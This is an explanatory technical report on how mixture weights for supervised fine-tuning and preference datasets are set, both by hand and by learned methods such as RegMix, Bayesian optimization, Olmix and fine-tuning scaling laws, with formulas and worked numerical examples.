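# Learned mixture weights for supervised fine-tuning and preference datasets

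## What dataset weights are and how they are set by hand

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it far more briefly on examples of how they want it to behave, such as worked solutions in mathematics, code, conversations and refusals of dangerous requests. This second stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, usually draws on many separate collections of examples, here called source datasets. A dataset's mixture weight is the share of the training it gets. The choice of weights matters because training for one skill can weaken another. For example, a model trained on a great deal of long mathematical reasoning may become worse at following simple instructions. Most developers have set the weights by judgement and repeated trial, but since 2023 researchers have proposed a range of methods that learn them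 instead.

### What the two kinds of fine-tuning data look like

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a dataset $D$ is a list of prompts $x$, each with an example answer $y$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

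which is small when the model finds the example answers probable. The sum runs over the answer only; developers normally mask the prompt.

Preference data has a different shape. Each item holds a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The older way to use such pairs was to fit a separate reward model to them and then run reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages. They start from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The usual statistical model of human choice (Bradley–Terry) uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. That leaves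 a loss on the language model itself, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the SFT model from which training starts), and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the reference. Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. At the first step both log-ratios are zero, so every pair in every dataset has the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however easy or hard it is. The gradient then pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected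 answer down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this emphasis on misranked pairs.

### Three quantities that go by the name of weight

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average SFT or DPO loss on the $i$-th of $k$ source datasets. A mixture is a vector $w = (w_1,\dots,w_k)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and training on it means minimizing $\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$. A training run can implement this in several ways, and papers use the word "weight" for all of them.

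The weight $w_i$ is most often a sampling probability, the chance that the next training example comes from dataset $i$. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses this definition. Alternatively, $w_i$ is a multiplier on the loss. The program then draws examples by some fixed rule and scales each dataset's contribution to the gradient by $w_i$. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) formulates deterministic loss reweighting as replacing the gradient of a randomly sampled batch with the expected gradient, so both methods push the model in the same direction on average. Raising a sampling probability shows the model more examples from a dataset, or the same ones more often, while raising a multiplier increases each example's effect on the gradient.

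The last meaning is a dataset's share of a fixed token budget, which can differ from its sampling probability because examples vary in length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which documents an open model with 7 billion parameters, lists 47.6 billion tokens for 2.9 million examples in the SFT stage of its reasoning version, and 3.4 billion tokens for 2.2 million examples in that of its instruction-following version. The reasoning examples are about ten times as long. If a developer drew equally often from two datasets like these, the reasoning data would make up roughly 91% of the tokens.

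A budget also turns weights into repeats. If the run lasts $B$ tokens and dataset $i$ holds $n_i$ tokens, then the model passes over that dataset

$$e_i = \frac{w_i B}{n_i}$$

times. The SFT data for a family of Portuguese models, which *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes, shows how lopsided the sizes can be: about 700 million tokens of general instruction following, 27 million of mathematics, 2.3 million of coding and 290,000 of summarization. The nine categories in its table add up to about 804 million tokens. Take that as the budget and give summarization a weight of just 1%. It must then fill 8 million tokens from a stock of 290,000, so the model reads every summarization example about 28 times.

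### Why nobody can try every mixture

What developers want from $w$ is a good model at the end of training. Let $J$ be the objective, a single number such as average validation loss, where lower is better. The problem is then

$$w^* \in \arg\min_{w} J\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i L_i(\theta).$$

Choosing dataset weights is a bilevel optimization problem. The outer problem is to search for the best weights, and scoring each candidate requires solving an inner problem, which is to train a model with those weights. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation, with validation loss as the outer objective and the weighted training losses as the inner one.

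No one trains a large model to an exact minimum, and Chen and colleagues note that $\theta^*(w)$ stands for whatever an approximate optimizer reaches on a finite budget. This matters for fine-tuning because a large model might be able to fit every source dataset almost perfectly, in which case any set of positive weights would give the same minimum. The weights would still affect the result, because training is short and starts from a particular model, and they affect how far the parameters move in each direction before the budget runs out. The formula also assumes a static mixture, with one fixed $w$, whereas a dynamic mixture requires a schedule of weights that change during training.

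Even in the static problem, there are quickly too many mixtures to try them all. If every weight must be a multiple of 10%, three datasets allow $\binom{12}{2} = 66$ mixtures, which a patient team could train, but ten datasets allow $\binom{19}{9} = 92{,}378$. At one hour per fine-tuning run, training on all of those would take ten and a half years of computing, not counting evaluation. The grid is also coarse, since the equal mixture is the only one that gives all ten datasets a non-zero share. Halving the step to 5% raises the count to just over 10 million.

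### Rules of thumb

Setting the weights by a fixed rule takes the least compute because it needs no training runs. Proportional weighting gives each dataset a share equal to its fraction of the total examples, which is the same as pooling all the examples and shuffling them. Equal weighting gives each of the $k$ datasets a share of $1/k$. Temperature sampling raises each proportional share to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting $T=1$ gives proportional weighting, and the mixture approaches equal weighting as $T$ grows. In the Portuguese data above, general instructions outweigh summarization by about 2,400 to 1 at $T=1$ and by 49 to 1 at $T=2$. Chen and colleagues list published values of $T$ between 1.43 and 3.33, all from multilingual models, where the aim is to keep languages with little data from vanishing from the mixture.

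UniMax, a capped weighting method in the same survey, limits repetition directly. It spreads the budget as evenly as possible while allowing at most $N$ passes over any dataset. The table applies three of these rules to the Portuguese data, with a budget of 804 million tokens and a cap of four passes. The shares were calculated for this report from the published sizes and are not those the developers used.

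| Category | Tokens available | Proportional | Equal | Capped at 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 700M | 87%, 1 pass | 11%, 0.13 passes | 48%, 0.55 passes |
| Mathematics | 27M | 3.4%, 1 pass | 11%, 3.3 passes | 13%, 4 passes |
| Coding | 2.3M | 0.3%, 1 pass | 11%, 39 passes | 1.1%, 4 passes |
| Summarization | 290K | 0.04%, 1 pass | 11%, 308 passes | 0.14%, 4 passes |

Equal weighting is the most extreme of the three, because it discards most of the largest dataset and trains on the smallest one 308 times. Proportional weighting avoids that, but it makes what the model learns depend on how much data somebody happened to collect. Filtering also changes dataset sizes. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes quality checks that kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning examples. Under proportional weighting, such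 a filter also greatly reduces the weight of reasoning data.

### Rounds of ablation

For a serious release, developers also run ablations. They train a model on a starting mixture, add, remove or resize one dataset, train again, and compare the benchmark scores. The change in scores when a dataset is removed entirely is its leave-one-dataset-out effect. One round over ten datasets takes eleven runs, far fewer than the grid, but changing one dataset at a time can miss interactions. If a model can learn the same skill from either of two datasets, removing just one may not visibly lower the scores, and a team could wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

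Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), became a common reference point because Ai2 published the datasets, code and evaluation tools along with the models. The recipe runs from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3 split its benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set, and removed from existing open datasets the examples that overlapped with the benchmarks. Both precautions matter for hand-tuned weights, because a team that revises its mixture many times against the same scores will partly fit it to those tests.

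Ai2's later recipe also builds on a base mix. For the instruction-following version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes data-mixing experiments on the previous model, Olmo 2, and a base mix of 100,000 examples derived from Olmo 2's SFT mix. The final SFT run, however, started from the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which improved the results significantly. Whether the same mixture was best for both starting models is an open question.

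The Olmo Hybrid team tripled the tool-use data in their reasoning mix, which raised its share from 2.5% to about 7%. If they did this by copying examples, the model would see each tool-use example six times over two epochs (full passes over the mixture). The ZGCM-1 team compared candidate mixtures across several abilities and found that too large a share of long-reasoning data reduced instruction following. They then repeatedly adjusted the balance of long-reasoning, direct-answer and instruction-following data before fixing the proportions.

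It is hard to tell how much room for improvement such tuning leaves. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares the Tülu 3 SFT mixture with SmolTalk, another prominent open collection, after labelling every example for task type and quality. It then builds a new mixture from the two, with 14% fewer examples than either, that matches or beats both on key benchmarks. The published mixtures could evidently be improved, but the gain came from selecting individual examples, so it does not show how far the dataset weights were from optimal.

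Manual tweaking remains common, according to Ai2's *Olmix* (2026), a framework for mixing data during model development, and practitioners have little way to know whether a different mixture would work better. Other teams have begun to replace part of this manual work with curve fitting. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes ablations of SFT data on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The developers fitted curves to the results to model the effect of each data category, then trained in two stages, one with diverse data and one with much more mathematics and code. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) also describes predicting the ratio between data types from measurements, but only after its developers had decided how to sample the mathematics data.

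### Where automatic weighting came from

Learning the weights developed in pretraining, where hand-tuning against benchmarks could mean training thousands of models. The landmark method is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which first trains a small reference model, of 280 million parameters, on default weights. It then trains a second small model, shifting the dataset weights during training towards the kind of text with the largest excess loss, which is the gap between the second model's loss and the reference model's. The weights multiplied the loss in this second run, and their averages over the run became the sampling probabilities for a model of 8 billion parameters. On The Pile, a text collection with 22 components, one set of web pages went from 11% of the mixture to 61%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points over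 the default weights, and the large model reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% of the compute used to train the large model.

Fine-tuning changes several of the conditions behind that result. Xie and colleagues trained every model from scratch, while fine-tuning begins from a fixed model that already has strengths and gaps. As Xu and colleagues point out, examples from a domain may help a model less if it is already strong there, so a good mixture for one starting model could be a poor one for another. A smaller proxy takes less compute to train, but it is also a different starting model, so the mixture that suits it may not suit the larger model. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets, so training routinely repeats them, and models overfit some sooner than others. In the *mSFT* (2026) experiments, which used 1,800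 training examples per sub-dataset, models had overfitted some datasets after ten epochs but not others in the same mixture.

Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in its objective. Pretraining methods usually minimize a loss, on the assumption that useful abilities will follow. Liu and colleagues consider that link unsettled for data mixing even in pretraining, because the weights most methods find have performed only slightly better than equal weights, and sometimes worse. Fine-tuning typically aims for a behaviour, such as solving the problem, keeping to the requested format or declining a dangerous request, and loss on example answers measures that behaviour only loosely. A model can assign a low probability to the exact wording of an example refusal and still refuse every time.

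## Predicting the best mixture from many small training runs

A developer can train models on a few dozen or a few hundred candidate mixtures, fit a function to the results, and search that function for the mixture with the best predicted result, rather than train a model on every candidate. The search takes seconds. The function, called a performance model, predicts the value of the objective from a set of mixture weights. The training runs used to fit it are called proxy runs, and they usually use a much smaller model than the one the developer ultimately wants to train.

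### RegMix step by step

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, set out a plain version of this approach for pretraining, using 17 components of The Pile. They begin by drawing random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate non-negative weights that sum to one. It takes a positive number $\alpha_i$ for each dataset. To make one draw, a program generates a gamma-distributed random number with shape $\alpha_i$ for each dataset and divides each number by their total. If $\alpha_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i$, the weight of dataset $i$ has

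$$\text{mean } \mu_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}{\alpha_0+1}}.$$

The ratios between the $\alpha_i$ set the average mixture, and their total sets how much individual draws vary around it. RegMix makes the ratios match the token counts and varies the total from 0.1 to 5. A dataset that holds half of all the tokens has an average weight of 50% whatever the total, but the standard deviation falls from 48 percentage points at a total of 0.1, where nearly every draw is almost entirely one dataset, to 20 points at a total of 5, where most draws give substantial weight to more than one dataset. Centring the draws on token counts also means that tiny datasets rarely get weights so large that a full-size run would need more tokens than they contain.

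The next step is to train a proxy model on each mixture. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained 512 of these 1-million-parameter models on 1 billion tokens each and recorded their losses on the web-page component of The Pile. They then fitted a regression that predicts this loss from the 17 weights. The fitted function can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. RegMix averages the 100 candidates with the lowest predicted loss and trains the large model on the resulting mixture.

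All of this assumes that if one mixture beats another on small models, it also beats it on large ones, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues call rank invariance. The losses need not match. To test this, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, using mixtures they had not used to fit the regressions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.97 for the better of two regressions and 0.88 for the other. Together, the proxy runs used about 2% of the compute needed to train one of these models. For a fixed proxy budget, adding runs improved predictions more than lengthening them. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

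### An example with three datasets

Suppose a team has a general instruction set, a maths set and a safety set, and wants the highest average benchmark score. It fine-tunes a model on each of 12 random mixtures, rounded here to the nearest 10%. The scores are invented, but the last two columns show real least-squares fits to them.

| General | Maths | Safety | Measured score | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
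|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 49.3 | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 47.2 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 31.7 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 46.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 47.1 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 45.5 | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 39.6 | 43.0 | 39.4 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 46.7 | 42.9 | 46.9 |
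| 20% | 70% | 10% | 45.0 | 45.4 | 44.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 47.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 |

Writing $g$, $m$ and $s$ for the three weights, the fitted functions are

$$\text{linear: } 52.2g + 44.7m + 36.5s,$$

$$\text{quadratic: } 40g + 35m + 25s + 40gm + 60gs + 40ms.$$

The linear function is highest at 100% general instructions, where it predicts 52.2. This is a poor recommendation, since the run with 80% general instructions scored worse than several more balanced ones. Fitting the function to more data would not help. A linear function rises steadily in one direction, so its maximum over all possible mixtures always includes a mixture with only one dataset, though other mixtures may tie with it.

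The product terms in the quadratic function allow two datasets to do more together than either does alone. The function peaks at 50% general, 25% maths and 25% safety, with a predicted score of 50.0, compared with 40 for general instructions alone. The best measured run, at 60/30/10, scored 50.2, but the quadratic predicts 49.0 for that mixture, with the other 1.2 points left as noise, so a team that simply picked the best run would have picked partly on luck. But the predictions for the two mixtures differ by only one point, which is less than the function's largest error, so it would be sensible to train both again before choosing.

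### What each kind of function can express

RegMix's linear version only avoids putting all the weight on a single data source because it averages its top 100 candidate mixtures, all drawn from the same Dirichlet distribution as the proxy mixtures. Other methods use nonlinear functions.

| Family | Prediction for weights $w$ | Free coefficients with 17 datasets | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $b_0 + b^\top w$ | 17 | RegMix |
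| Quadratic | $a + b^\top w + w^\top C w$ | 153 | MoDoMoDo |
| Log-linear | $c + \exp(A^\top w)$ | 18 per task | Olmix |
| Boosted trees | sum of many small decision trees | no fixed number | RegMix, CLIMB |
| Gaussian process | weighted combination of past results | a few settings | ADMIRE-BayesOpt, DUET |

*MoDoMoDo* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the quadratic. It is easy to interpret because each pair of datasets has its own interaction term, but the number of terms grows with the square of the number of datasets. With three datasets it has six coefficients, which 12 runs are enough to fit. With 17 datasets, it would take at least 153 runs for the fit to have a unique solution.

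The log-linear function describes diminishing returns. As the share of a useful dataset grows, the loss on a task falls quickly, then more slowly, towards a floor $c$. For a single task, the best mixture is still a corner, as with the linear function, because the exponential doesn't change the order of any two mixtures. But developers usually care about many tasks, and the sum of one fitted function per task can be lowest in the interior. Adding some maths data to a mixture that has none reduces the maths loss a lot, while adding more to a mixture that already has plenty reduces it only a little and takes tokens from everything else.

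Boosted trees split the mixtures by thresholds, such as "more than 12% code", and add up the corrections from many trees. They can fit almost any interaction, including sudden changes, but they need many runs to place the thresholds well, and their predictions are flat beyond the outermost runs. In RegMix, boosted trees fitted to 512 runs reached a rank correlation of 0.97.

A Gaussian process assumes only that similar mixtures give similar results. The usual measure of similarity between mixtures $w$ and $w'$ is

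$$k(w,w') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w-w'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the fit sets the length scale $\ell$, the distance over which results stay related. The prediction for a new mixture draws mainly on the results of nearby ones. Unlike the other families as these methods use them, it comes with an uncertainty, small near past runs and large in unexplored regions.

### Choosing each run after seeing the last

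RegMix fixes all its mixtures in advance, so many of its runs go to poor regions. Bayesian optimization uses the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to choose runs one at a time. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, choose the mixture with the greatest expected improvement over $y^*$, the best score so far:

$$\mathrm{EI}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; y(w) - y^*)\big].$$

Suppose the best score so far is 50.2. One candidate has a predicted score of 50.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an expected improvement of 0.12 points. Another has a predicted score of 49.0 with a standard deviation of 3, which gives an expected improvement of 0.69 points. The method trains on the second candidate, despite its lower prediction, because it has a real chance of being much better. After the run, the method refits the Gaussian process and repeats.

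*DUET* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for the same purpose. When the objective is a loss, it chooses the mixture with the lowest $\mu(w) - \beta\sigma(w)$, the predicted loss minus $\beta$ times the uncertainty of that prediction. A larger $\beta$ means more exploration. DUET is meant for developers who cannot see the data their models will be judged on, for instance because users' conversations are encrypted, and who receive only a noisy overall rating of each model.

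ADMIRE-BayesOpt can also choose the size of the next proxy model. For each candidate mixture and model size, it estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about the best achievable score, divides that by the compute the run would use, and picks the pair with the highest ratio. In practice it starts almost entirely with small models and moves to larger ones as the small ones stop being informative.

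*CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also iterates, but without estimating uncertainty. It trains proxy models on some random mixtures and fits boosted trees to the results. It then uses the trees to rank all the untried mixtures, picks the next batch at random from the top of the ranking, trains on it and refits. The random pick keeps the search from concentrating on a single guess. RegMix is the special case with one round. CLIMB searches over mixtures of 21 clusters of web text in three rounds. Models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters trained on its mixtures beat the same models trained on RegMix's and DoReMi's. CLIMB's proxy models continued from small models already trained on 10 trillion tokens, so their starting point is closer to that of fine-tuning than if they had been trained from scratch.

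*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also gets more information from each run, by fitting the regression to the whole loss curve of each proxy model. It uses the regression to change the mixture at five points during training. With 128 proxy models, it averaged about 48% on 13 tasks, compared with 47.4% for RegMix with 512. This was again pretraining, on The Pile.

### What Olmix found when it compared the choices

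Each of these methods used its own regression, proxy size and number of runs, and each paper reported a good fit. In February 2026, Ai2's Olmix study compared these choices directly. All of its results are from pretraining. The main experiments mixed 24 topics of web text and trained target models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The objective was bits per byte averaged over 52 tasks, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model per byte of text, so lower is better.

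Proxy models with 1 million parameters were too small. Their rank correlation with the target models was 0.73, while models with 15 million or more reached about 0.89 or better. Ai2 settled on proxies with 30 million parameters. It also examined RegMix's published code and found that the "1M" models there have closer to 15 million parameters, so the two results are consistent.

The log-linear function needs $m+1$ runs for a unique fit with $m$ datasets. To find how many runs are enough, Ai2 repeated the search with 6, 12, 18 and 24 datasets, using $c(m+1)$ runs with $c$ from 1 to 5. The error depended on $c$ and hardly at all on $m$, and it was close to zero from $c=3$ onwards. This gives the rule of at least $3(m+1)$ runs, which is 12 for three datasets, 54 for 17 and 75 for 24. Earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of datasets.

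The number of runs also explains why earlier papers disagreed about the best regression. With 25 runs, a power-law function fitted best. From 75 runs onward, the log-linear function consistently fitted best, and with 118 runs its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the true results on held-out mixtures. Boosted trees still did not fit well with 118 runs. Among the mixtures chosen by fitting each type of regression to 128 runs, the log-linear function's mixture produced the best 1-billion-parameter model.

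Fitting a separate function to each task also helped. It led to 0.765 bits per byte, against 0.774 for a single function fitted to the average, even though results on single tasks are noisier. The geometry above suggests that this may be because a single log-linear function of the average has its minimum at a corner, so other parts of the method must move the mixture away from it.

Ai2 got a better model by penalising distance from the proportional mixture than by using the exact minimum of the fitted function, even though the penalty worsened the predicted score. Without a penalty, the search tends to select mixtures for which the function's predictions are too favourable. Ai2 also limited the target run to four passes over any dataset. Applying this limit only during the final search gave a score of 0.765. Applying it to the proxy mixtures as well gave a worse score, 0.786, probably because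 the regression was then fitted to too narrow a range of mixtures.

Datasets change during development, and each change in principle requires new proxy runs. To reduce the number of runs, Ai2 freezes the ratios among the unaffected datasets, treats them as one block, and searches again only over the block and whatever changed. Over five updates, this kept 95% of the gain from full recomputation with 74% fewer proxy runs.

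### Why the proxy runs cost more in fine-tuning

RegMix is practical because its proxy models are very small. Each has a thousandth of the target model's parameters and trains on a twenty-fifth of the tokens, so it uses 1/25,000 of the target run's compute, and 512 of them use about 2%. Fine-tuning has no equivalent proxy, because the starting model has typically trained on trillions of tokens and nobody can make a 10-million-parameter copy with the same strengths and gaps. A model that small also could not do most of the benchmark tasks, so its scores would hardly vary with the mixture.

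Each proxy run must therefore fine-tune a real model. A team can use a smaller model from the same family, fewer examples, or a method that updates only a small number of parameters. For a target model with 7 billion parameters and 17 datasets, the $3(m+1)$ rule gives 54 runs. If these runs use a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and the same number of examples, together they need about four times as much compute as the final run. If they use the target model itself, they need 54 times as much. This may still be feasible, since fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, but it is a strong reason to choose the runs carefully.

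As Xu and colleagues put it, a fitted optimum also has to transfer twice, from the mixtures tried to untried ones and from the proxy to the full-size model. The rank correlations from RegMix and Olmix do not establish how well the second transfer works when both models are pretrained.

### Tests on fine-tuning data

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these methods on SFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of the 17 datasets in Tülu 3, using 200,000 examples per run. They trained on 256 mixtures at 0.5 billion parameters, 128 at 3 billion and 76 at 7 billion, which took 13,119 GPU-hours in total, or about 28 per run. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution centred on Tülu 3's hand-tuned weights. Each competing method then looked up the finished results one at a time and recommended a mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model. The test therefore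 measured how well the methods found the best of the 76 mixtures already run at that size, which may not include the best mixture possible.

ADMIRE-BayesOpt and RegMix both found mixtures that beat Tülu 3's hand-tuned weights, whether the proxies had 0.5 or 3 billion parameters, while DoReMi's weights did worse. Bayesian optimization reached its recommendation about twice as fast as RegMix when all the proxy runs used the full-size model, and 19 times as fast when they all used the smallest. The version that chooses its own model sizes needed about 94 hours of training time, and the baselines needed 4.4 times as much. It was also the only method that found the best of the 76 mixtures.

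The speed-ups are larger than the gains in quality. The 76 models' average scores all fall between roughly 57% and 60%, and using 7-billion-parameter proxies instead of 0.5-billion ones raised the final score from 59.19% to 59.35%. The comparison also favors Bayesian optimization more than it may appear to, because the RegMix baseline chose its runs at random and used a linear model instead of the boosted trees that did best in the original work.

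In this test, an exponential function much like Olmix's log-linear one failed to find a mixture better than the hand-tuned one. This doesn't show that the shape is unsuited to fine-tuning, because Chen, Ouyang and colleagues fitted it to a single average score, and in that form it can rank mixtures in exactly the same ways as the linear function, which succeeded. The exponential more likely failed because it is hard to fit to noisy scores. Nobody seems to have tried Olmix's per-task version on these 460 runs, though the results are public and the test would need no new training.

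DUET offers a second positive result on a smaller scale. Chen, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from nine datasets, updating only a small part of the model. They started with 50 random mixtures and used Bayesian optimization to choose ten more. The resulting models beat those from equal weights, from DoReMi and from a method that selects examples by their gradients. This held even when the team removed the training data most like the test, such as the maths set when testing on maths problems. Part of the gain came from DUET also picking the more useful examples within each dataset. In an ablation, the optimized weights improved on equal weights, and the choice of examples added a further improvement.

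Outside text-only SFT, Liang and colleagues applied their quadratic function to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, on models that handle both images and text. According to Xu and colleagues, the learned mixtures improved generalisation across abilities. *DaMo* (2025) fine-tunes multimodal models to operate mobile phones, and fits a small neural network that takes both the mixture weights and the training step as inputs. Including the training step suits fine-tuning in particular, because scores on one planning task rose and then fell sharply as the model overfitted, and a function of the mixture weights alone could not represent that.

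## Scaling laws that yield fine-tuning weights

The performance models described so far apply to a single training budget. A team that fits one to runs of 5 million tokens and then trains on 200 million has to assume that the best mixture stays the same. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its data, size or compute grows. Because the amount of data is one of its inputs, it can give different weights for different budgets. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) derives a law of this kind for SFT. It predicts the loss on each source dataset from the number of tokens of each kind in the mixture, and the chosen weights minimize the sum of these predicted losses.

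### Building the formula

The derivation starts with a single dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, and found that the loss of each model roughly followed a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data $D$:

$$L(D) = C D^{-\beta} + E.$$

$E$ is a floor that more data cannot lower. The other term is the reducible loss, and doubling the data multiplies it by $2^{-\beta}$.

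In a mixture, a model can also get better at maths by training on code. To account for this, Li and colleagues borrowed an idea from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which compared models trained only on Python code with models trained on ordinary text first and then on Python. The paper defined "effective data transferred" as the amount of extra Python the first kind of model would need to match the second. For a small model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training on text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python.

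Li and colleagues treat the other datasets in the mixture as the source of the transfer. If the mixture has $N$ tokens and dataset $i$ supplies $N_i$ of them, the others supply $N - N_i$, and the formula counts these as $k_i (N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ extra tokens of dataset $i$. Adding them to $N_i$ in the power law gives

$$L_i = C_i\big(N_i + k_i (N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i.$$

The table gives the values Li and colleagues fitted for Llama 3.2 3B on a mixture of general instructions, maths and code.

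| Parameter | Meaning | Instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_i$ | reducible loss at one unit of effective data | 1.1562 | 0.7512 | 0.9820 |
| $\beta_i$ | how fast the reducible loss shrinks | 0.0510 | 0.0430 | 0.0439 |
| $k_i$ | how much one unit of other data is worth | 0.1948 | 0.0401 | 0.1235 |
| $\alpha_i$ | how fast the transfer grows with more of the other data | 0.5288 | 0.4467 | 0.5235 |
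| $E_i$ | loss that remains however much data there is | 1.0967 | 1.4934 | 1.2679 |

The evidence for the transfer term is weaker than its origin suggests. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a law with a similar shape, but its inputs are the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set and the number of model parameters. They did not vary the amount of text, which corresponds to $N-N_i$. They also measured transfer only to Python, and noted that other pairs of datasets might not follow a power law.

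### The trial runs and the fit

The method first trains a baseline model on equal amounts of every dataset, 660,000 tokens of each in this example. It then changes one dataset at a time to a third, a half, two times and three times its original size, training a new model for each change. For $K$ datasets this takes $1+4K$ runs, which is 13 for three datasets and 69 for 17. Ai2's rule for the log-linear function requires 54 runs for 17 datasets. The trial sets are small enough that one pass over all 13 takes about 29 million tokens, compared with 200 million for a single run at the largest budget in the paper.

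Li and colleagues fit each dataset's curve to five measurements, the baseline and that dataset's own four variations. They minimize the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones, so that one odd run cannot dominate the fit. They also cap the transferred amount at $N-N_i$, so that a token of other data never counts for more than a token of the dataset itself.

Five measurements are very few for five parameters. The runs also vary only the size of dataset $i$ and keep the amount of other data fixed, so $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is the same number in all five. The fit can estimate that number but not $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ separately. This matters because the final mixture contains far more of the other data than the trials did, and $\alpha_i$ determines how much the transfer grows.

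Li and colleagues measured every validation loss in each of the same 13 runs, and found that adding instruction data also lowered the losses on maths and code. The fit doesn't use this direct evidence of transfer, because the curve for maths is based only on the runs in which the amount of maths changed.

### Solving for the weights

For a budget of $N_0$ tokens, dataset $i$ receives $w_iN_0$ of them, and the problem becomes

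$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[C_i\big(w_iN_0 + k_i(N_0-w_iN_0)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i\Big], \qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

This is easy to solve because the sum is convex, so any local minimum is also global. When $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1, the effective data inside the large brackets is a concave function of $w_i$. Raising it to the power $-\beta_i$ gives a convex function, because a convex, decreasing function of a concave function is convex. A standard solver finds the weights almost instantly, and solving for a new budget requires no new runs.

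At the minimum, one more token must lower the total loss equally whichever dataset it comes from, as long as every dataset has a positive weight. If the transfer is small, this condition is

$$C_i\beta_i N_i^{-(1+\beta_i)} = \text{the same value for every } i.$$

The first token of a dataset is then extremely valuable, so every dataset gets some weight. Li and colleagues present this balance as a theorem, "No Domains Left Behind". The guarantee is weaker with a larger transfer term, because the other datasets can substitute for the missing one. Under the theorem, a dataset can still get zero weight if its first token would help no more than another token from the other datasets.

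### What the published parameters imply

All the exponents in the table are close to 0.045, so the best weights are roughly proportional to $C_i\beta_i$. These products are 0.059 for instructions, 0.032 for maths and 0.043 for code, which gives approximate weights of 44%, 24% and 32%. Solving the full problem for 20 million tokens gives weights of 41%, 26% and 34%.

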